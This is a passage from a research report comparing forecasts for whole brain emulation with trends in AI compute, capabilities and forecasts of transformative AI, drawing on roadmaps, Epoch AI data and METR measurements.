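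Pooling data from several animals reduces the recording needed from each. Mineault and colleagues report that reusing the shared core of the eight-mouse vision network cut the recording needed for a new mouse from 76 minutes to 16, with no loss of accuracy.

The shared core needs far more data than the parts fitted to each mouse's neurons. Mineault and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each, using mouse V1 data, and found that the number a was 1.13 for the mouse-specific parts and 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, going from 50 to 80 percent of the maximum takes about 3.4 times as much data for the mouse-specific parts and about 10,000 times as much for the core.

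This is fairly encouraging for low-fidelity emulation. If people resemble mice in this respect, the part of a model specific to one person would need little recording, and the data-hungry shared core could be built from recordings of many people. Recent growth in human recording has come mostly from implanting more people, which is the kind of growth a shared core needs. But those implants would have to record from the areas that matter for thinking, not mainly from the motor cortex.

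In OmniMouse, Willeke and colleagues tested scaling on a much larger dataset by training models of several sizes on different amounts of data. More data improved the predictions at every model size, but making the model larger stopped helping beyond a moderate size. In language modelling, where text is plentiful, larger models have driven much of the progress. For the brain, the shortage is in recordings rather than computing. Willeke and colleagues suggest that still larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as has happened with language models, but so far they have observed only steady improvement.

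Other results conflict with theirs, or at least complicate them. Willeke and colleagues review several:

- Jiang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the usual scaling laws apply to recordings of single neurons, and argued that the benefit of more data depends on how much recording sessions differ from one another.
- *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* found that this variability limits the gains and that training on more data can't fully overcome it.
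- Duan and colleagues (2025) found that longer recordings improved predictions, mostly using data from zebrafish.
- Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that larger models matched behaviour better, while their match to neural activity levelled off.

The last result makes neural prediction a more doubtful measure of progress towards emulation. If a model can get better at matching behaviour without getting better at matching neurons, a high score on one may be only weak evidence of success at the other.

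These studies measure how well a model predicts neural activity, or fairly simple behaviour such as movement, usually over short periods and in familiar conditions. None tests whether a model of one individual would make that individual's choices in an unfamiliar situation or have its memories, and none compares a model trained only on an individual's behaviour with one trained on the same behaviour plus neural recordings. Researchers could make that comparison in rodents by recording the same animals with cameras and electrodes for several weeks, training one model with the neural data and one without, and testing which better predicts what each animal does in a task absent from both models' training data. If the two did equally well, more neural recording of that kind would not bring a low-fidelity emulation any closer.

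## When do emulation roadmaps expect a human emulation?

In most roadmaps for whole brain emulation, researchers would preserve a brain after death, slice it, image the slices and build a model from the wiring, so they would not need to record a living human brain. Optimistic dates for a human emulation made this way fall before 2050, and pessimistic ones around 2100 or later.

### The 2008 roadmap

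Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked when a computer that could run a human brain in real time would become affordable. The answer depends on how much detail the emulation needs, so they listed 11 levels, from modules that stand for whole mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels they multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and by the number of updates per second. Level 5 tracks the electrical state of many small compartments within each neuron, which gives

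10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²² FLOP/s

They then extrapolated past trends in computing prices to estimate when $1 million would buy a machine that fast. Computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s needed | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
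|---|---|---|---|
| 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: electrical state within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6: the same plus chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8: states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser level might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend, a human emulation before mid-century requires a very large budget. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million moves the date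 from 2068 to 2049.

The supercomputer dates look too early for a $1 million machine. They match a starting point of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, roughly the speed of the Roadrunner supercomputer, which Sandberg and Bostrom price at about $100 million elsewhere in the roadmap. Getting the same speed for $1 million would take another 7.4 years on their trend, which moves level 5 from 2033 to 2041.

The trend for ordinary computers has proved more accurate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* implies a price of about $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and puts its speed at 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on this kind of work. At that price, $1 million rents 11 chips for five years, which together perform about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is close to the 10¹⁵ projected for 2023 from the ordinary-computer trend. By the supercomputer trend, even with the later start, $1 million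 should now buy about a thousand times as much.

All these dates refer only to when computer hardware will be sufficient. They are the earliest years an emulation would be possible, provided that scanning and neuroscience are also ready by then.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience to the calculation. A Monte Carlo model draws the uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Each had its own required level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future price of computing, a year in which scanning succeeds, and a year in which neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives when the last piece is in place:

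arrival = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median year was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough.

Sandberg guessed that large-scale work on scanning would begin at a random point in the 30 years after 2014 and then take about a decade, by analogy with mapping the human genome. That puts a successful scan at around 2040 on average. He used a wider spread for neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to estimate, and described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

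The result also depends heavily on the assumed price of computing. Sandberg used an S-shaped curve that flattens as computers approach a final limit. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a reply to an earlier version of the model on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that this curve puts costs near a floor by about 2040. In a later version, Sandberg tried a plain exponential, and the median arrival date moved later, to 2115, even though removing the floor would be expected to bring emulation sooner. The exponential followed the slow average growth of many decades and missed the speed-up after 2000, which the S-curve could fit. With a different set of historical prices, the S-curve gave a median of 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51 percent of those scenarios.

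The choice of curve alone moves the median date by about half a century. Growth fits for neural recording are also sensitive to the choice of curve. The model does not include recordings of living human brains, so faster growth in recording would change its dates only if it helped neuroscientists interpret scans.

### Forecasts at the 2023 workshop

Speakers at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop gave dates ranging from 2028 to some time in the next century. The earliest came from Robert McIntyre of Nectome, who discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a project could scan every synapse in about a year for less than $100 million. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, would then learn how the brain's structure produces its activity.

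The cost estimate looks far too low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that a human scan would cost $100 billion with present electron microscopes, or $4 billion with an optimised set-up that nobody has built yet. McIntyre also wanted to work on simpler brains first. A human upload by 2028 is very unlikely, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain and less than two years remain.

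David Dalrymple assumed that advanced AI might arrive within ten years and asked what an uploading project would have to do in that time, so his ten years are a deadline rather than a forecast. His plan used antibodies to label the receptors at each synapse in preserved tissue. Experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown, brain-like tissue, would show how the labelled structures behave, and AI would fill in the missing parameters. He acknowledged that tracing axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, would be difficult.

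According to the workshop's summary of his talk, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in "the next century", which could mean the next hundred years or the 2100s. His talk was about what an economy full of cheap emulations would look like, and he gave no technical case for the date.

Other speakers thought people were worrying about the wrong part of the problem. Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation said that collecting data is not enough, because researchers also have to work out the right model and its parameters from the data, and small errors add up. Renaud Jolivet noted that models usually omit glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and that nobody has good computational models of what they do. If either is right, a fast scanner would bring the date forward by less than McIntyre expected.

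### Dates from 2026

Schons gives the most detailed recent estimate in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a companion essay to the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report. He expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that works, he suggests a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

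Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. His dates for a human emulation therefore range from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He based his estimates for the first step on dozens of conversations with experts and on technological trends, and each later step depends on the one before it. If the fly takes the full eight years, until 2034, only about five years remain to emulate a mouse in the 2030s.

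The budget of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation also depends on mapping becoming several times cheaper over the next two decades. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage.

The late-2040s date is for a generic emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains and to lack any particular person's memories or personality. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the date is for an emulation whose connection strengths stay fixed, so it could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't learn. This reading is debatable, because Schons lists changing connections among the parts that any viable emulation needs. If it is correct, an emulation that could hold a job or advise on AI safety would come later than the published date.

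In May 2026 an article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described human emulation as likely "a few decades away". This is not an independent estimate, because the article covers the same 2025 report, which Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote. The article also repeats the report's estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish.

The optimistic date was "before mid-century" in 2008 and "by the late 2040s" in 2026, so it has hardly moved in 18 years. This is mildly encouraging, because forecasts for difficult technologies often slip by a year every year. However, the 2008 date was based on the price of computers, while the 2026 date is based mostly on the expected cost of collecting data.

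### Why the dates depend on dead brains

Distinguishing the synapses in a human brain requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, which no method can reach in a living brain. Preserved tissue avoids the limits that depth and heat place on living recordings, and it stays still during imaging, however long that takes. A project can also scan one brain twice as fast by buying twice as many microscopes.

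To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve the brain and cut it into extremely thin slices. They photograph each slice with electron microscopes, and software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People then proofread the result for places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The same steps work in most species, whereas recording neural activity in a new species often requires a new method.

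The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons both report that recent projects in small animals such as fruit flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has therefore fallen by a factor of 165 in nearly 40 years, halving about every five years.

This trend alone is too slow for a human emulation in the 2040s. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost to fall to about one cent per neuron, 10,000 times below today's cost for small animals. At this rate, that takes a little over 13 halvings, or about 70 years. Even this estimate is optimistic, because mammalian neurons are larger and more branched. Proofreading one fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. According to Schons, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron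 in rodents.

Proofreading also made up most of the cost in a 2023 estimate for a complete mouse connectome by Wellcome, a British research foundation, as Schons recounts it. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The project could take up to 17 years. Schons says the estimate made brain emulation seem absurd to him at the time.

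He changed his mind because of three advances, and his dates depend on them:

- Expansion microscopy swells preserved tissue to as much as 20 times its original size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the synapses. Dyes can then show which proteins are present, which electron microscopes mostly cannot.
- E11 Bio, a nonprofit, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that act as barcodes and make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart.
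- PATHFINDER, software from Google Research, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

If the last figure holds for a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $1,000 to about $12.50 per neuron, or roughly $900 million for all 70 million neurons. Schons is more optimistic and thinks the three advances together could make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million.

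Other forecasts for the mouse are less optimistic. Researchers estimate that a complete map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If the complete map arrives in the late 2030s, a mouse emulation in the same decade looks unlikely, and human emulation would probably be delayed too.

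Scanning a human brain would be a huge project even with automatic proofreading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a scan with the best demonstrated form of expansion microscopy would take one microscope 900,000 years. With faster optics, which exist but do not yet have the required resolution, it would take about 16,000 years. A project could then finish in one year with 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers. This would be expensive but conceivable, unlike recording every neuron in a living human brain.

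### What the dates say about recordings

The roadmap dates are for emulations built from scans of a preserved brain, and don't apply to those built from neural recordings, which need different data. Scanning a preserved brain in the 2040s could work even if brain implants stopped improving. It might also be possible to build an emulation by training a model on implant data before anyone maps a mouse brain, if the model needs only a sample of a person's neurons.

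Recording every neuron is too slow to compete with scanning as a way to build a human emulation. Even the fastest fit for electrodes with a constant doubling time puts a complete human recording in the next century, decades after the optimistic dates for scanning. To beat scanning, a recording-based project would therefore have to aim for a low-fidelity emulation. Rough guesses from the 2024 workshop put low-fidelity emulation between 2031 and 2044, before Schons's date for a scanned brain.

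Researchers who scan brains to emulate them still need recordings of neural activity, mainly from animals. A connectome shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each one responds, so researchers tune their models until the simulated activity matches the recordings. The most useful data combine a connectome and activity recordings from the same animal. In one such project, researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same brain. Schons says these datasets have cost more than $10 million since 2019, and that researchers expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

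For larger brains, he expects researchers to infer activity from structure and molecular labels, using what they learn in small animals. He calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it works, the scanning route needs very good recordings of small brains and relatively little recording from people. The growth of human implants would then have little effect on when a scanned brain can be emulated.

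If the inference fails, the late-2040s date fails with it, and progress would depend on recording much more activity in large brains.

### From a shortage of computing to a shortage of data

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to be held back mainly by limited computing power and funding for scanning facilities. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described models as severely limited by data. They also named memory and the links between chips, ahead of processing speed, as the main hardware problems for simulating mammalian brains.

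Part of the reason is that estimates of the computing required have fallen. The 2008 figure for level 5 was based on 10¹⁵ compartments, about 10,000 per neuron. A detailed scenario from the 2025 report uses five compartments per neuron and needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 700 times less than the 2008 figure. Nobody has shown that five compartments are enough, so some of the apparent progress comes from a change of assumption.

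*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that real-time emulation in this scenario would take about 200,000 H100s at 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s each, with 98 percent of the computation used for synapses. A program could skip the synapses that are idle, which is most of them at any moment, and use less precise arithmetic for the rest. These savings would reduce the requirement to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

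Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer still has to store every idle synapse. The memo estimates that the stored state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes and that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 3 petabytes takes 37,500 of them. The lower part of the range therefore seems to require compressing the data, perhaps by leaving out some synapses. Schons estimates a similar total of 20,000 chips for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, and 20 for a mouse brain.

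An emulation this size would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, or about $175 million to $700 million a year. This is far too expensive for ordinary work, but a government or a large AI company could afford it today. The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each.

Researchers have already come close to running a model with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, and the chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from other chips. Michael Andregg, who works on computing hardware, had said at the 2023 workshop that estimates often leave out this delay.

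The Fudan model lacked data about the brain's wiring. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A computer ten times faster would have run the model more quickly without making these estimates more accurate.

Researchers still can't emulate even the worm *C. elegans*, although it has about 300 neurons and they have had its wiring diagram since 1986. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. The McGovern Institute quotes Davy Deng, who works on digital brains at MIT, as saying that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole worm as it behaves.

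Fruit fly emulation is further along. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons to model how a fly responds to sugar. Activity in the model matched recordings from real flies reasonably well during feeding and grooming. But the team kept most of the simulated brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

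Emulating learning may require the most expensive data. Researchers would have to measure how neurons of many types change over hours and days after different inputs, but current methods of seeing a synapse in full detail destroy it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need. At the high end, this step would cost more than the lower estimate for scanning a human brain.

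### How earlier projects turned out

The best-known attempts to simulate a mammalian brain fell far short of their goals. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and said in a 2009 TED talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The team had measured only a small fraction of the connections directly and used general rules to fill in the rest.

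Markram also led the European Union's Human Brain Project in its first years. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 with a planned budget of about €1 billion, and its original aims included simulating a whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards building shared databases and software for neuroscience, which produced useful tools but no human emulation.

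These failures are strong evidence against forecasts that assume a large budget and a fast computer are enough, but weaker evidence against current plans, which start with small animals and better data. Blue Brain began with mammalian cortex, where nobody had a complete wiring map to check the model against, whereas fly modellers can compare a simulation with a full connectome and the behaviour of a whole animal.

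The field's record with small animals is not good either. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, but 18 years later nobody has fully emulated even the worm. Schons attributes part of the delay to the difficulty of recording from it. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, so the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons. These difficulties are a good reason not to treat the worm as a simple test of whether emulation can work, but they also show that a problem that looks minor on a roadmap can take decades to solve.

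The forecast for the fruit fly and zebrafish will provide a fairer test between 2029 and 2034. If researchers have produced a validated emulation of either animal by 2034 that learns and shows a range of natural behaviour, Schons's dates for the mouse and the human will deserve more trust. If they have not, the forecast of a human emulation in the 2040s will be very hard to defend.

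## How fast is conventional AI advancing?

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If that rate continued until 2034, the latest year Schons gives for a fruit fly emulation, training compute would be about 400,000 times what it is now. Growth probably can't stay that fast for so long, but it could slow a great deal and still outpace neural recording.

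### Compute, clusters and algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold to sixfold each year (90 percent interval). Over ten years, fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by about a million, fivefold by nearly ten million and sixfold by about 60 million.

Recent growth is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend has held since then, the largest run should now be eight or nine times bigger. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is enough for a run that size. If the whole site trained one model at a third of its maximum 8-bit speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six days and finish a run nine times larger in under two months.

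Estimates for the largest computing clusters are somewhat lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. That estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and opening dates within plausible errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. A data centre is also not quite the same as a training cluster, since a company can split one site between several jobs or link several sites together.

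Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site should then reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would bring the record back close to its trend.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in compute itself, this gives 14-fold annual growth in what researchers call effective compute. This figure is rough because some improvements only help in large models, so the two growth rates are not independent.

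The price of running a finished model has fallen even faster, 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. This decline is a poor measure of algorithmic progress because cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower prices.

### Side by side with neural recording

The table compares these rates with the doubling times for recorded neurons from earlier in the report. The last column shows how much each quantity would grow in ten more years at a constant rate.

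| Quantity | Period measured | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 10 million-fold |
| Largest AI data centre | since August 2024 | 7 months | 150,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2012–2023 | 8 months | 33,000-fold |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 months | 10,000-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
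| Neurons recorded by imaging | to 2021 | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes, fastest fit | to 2021 | 3.6 years | 7-fold |
| Neurons recorded by electrodes, 2011 fit | 1950s–2011 | 7.4 years | 2.6-fold |

On the 2011 fit, the number of recorded neurons doubles every 7.4 years, and training compute would grow about 150,000-fold in that time. On the imaging fit, training compute would grow 25-fold for each doubling of recorded neurons.

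Only Neuralink's total hours of use have grown at anything like the pace of AI, and that count started from zero in 2024.

### Why the compute trend should not be extended for ten years

The simplest reason to expect growth in training compute to slow is its cost. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and better chips account for most of the remaining growth in compute. If the largest training run costs $1 billion today, ten more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise that to $276 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year.

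Companies would come under financial strain much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and that this spending is quadrupling annually. Four more years of that growth would bring it to $10 trillion a year, about a third of US output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need savings or outside money to keep expanding. An August case study by the institute still concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These findings are compatible, because investors may well fund the next two years of growth without being willing to fund the next ten.

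Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they held a quarter of the total and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would hold all of it within three years. After that, as Epoch AI points out, their compute could grow only as fast as total production.

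Power is another constraint. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would grow from one gigawatt to 4,000 gigawatts in ten years, more than the average output of all the world's power stations today.

Part of the growth in compute has also come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI found have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and the largest runs should reach that length around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth will drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers compensate by using more chips at once.

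None of these limits looks likely to stop growth in the next two or three years. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so many of the sites for 2028 are already under construction, and Epoch AI thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. If compute grew fivefold a year until then, and afterwards only as fast as chip performance per dollar, it would still grow nearly 7,000-fold in ten years. Even if budgets stayed at today's level, better chips would increase compute 54-fold over the same period, which is more than the growth in neural recording under the most optimistic fit. There is therefore reason to expect AI to stay ahead even if the fivefold trend ends.

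### What the systems can do

Compute is only an input, so judging how near transformative AI is also requires measures of what the models can do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon thus has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes skilled people two hours, though it often finishes much faster than they do.

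In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161), and every 89 days since 2024. A correction that METR (2026) described in March lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling.

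The long tasks are a bigger problem, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with this task set.

The same proportional increase in the horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably makes progress in 2024 look faster than it was, because the leading models' horizons were in the easier range that year. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, because their horizons had already reached about an hour by then.

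*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that METR released on 20 November 2026 as evidence of abilities that are getting harder to measure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential for some abilities but that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but good judgement is much harder to check.

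The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top with 166 points.

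A point on the index has no obvious meaning by itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at an 80 percent success rate. By that rule, fourteen points a year would be a doubling every 4.3 months. The index and the horizons agree quite well, but both rely on tasks with clear answers, so they could share the same bias.

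### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress could accelerate even if growth in compute does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this so far. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 times on the company's own capability index. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

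Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on everyday research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete with a 23 percent success rate at least doubled in seven months.

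Naam reaches a much more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of data by requiring an 80 percent success rate. He calculates that AI achieves this on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the OpenAI figure has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine and six hours. He adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so his reading is not the harshest possible.

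These results are compatible, because an agent that completes half of its three-hour tasks can still be unreliable on short ones if the work is messy. Which number matters depends on how AI is used. A researcher who can check the results gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a fully automated laboratory would need much higher reliability. Naam acknowledges that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At one doubling every seven months, closing that gap would take about four years, so his evidence is stronger against a date of 2027 than against one in the early 2030s.

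### When do forecasters expect transformative AI?

The milestones that forecasters use range from automating AI research to automating every job.

The shortest forecasts came after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sees at least an even chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a system by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.

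*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gave a median estimate of three years to AGI. It forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a large share of compute and could no longer expand as quickly.

AI companies have published dates too. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies see unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade.

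Broader groups give later dates. The forecasting website Metaculus asks when one system will pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI exists. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023.

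| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI research fully automated | at least 50% in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, 2026 | the same | under 50% in 2027 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | automated AI researcher | target of March 2028 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | AGI | median about 2029 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | one system passes all four tests | median in the early 2030s |
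| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Bostrom agrees that AGI exists | experts 46%, superforecasters 21% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | every occupation can be fully automated | 50% by 2116 |

The two rows from AI Impacts show that rewording the question can easily move a forecast of AGI by decades. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, yet the researchers put the second milestone 69 years after the first.

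The forecasts also differ partly because they were made at different times. The latest dates in the table come from the oldest forecasts, which were made before most of the progress described above. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023, a year after the previous one, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

### Have experts been too cautious?

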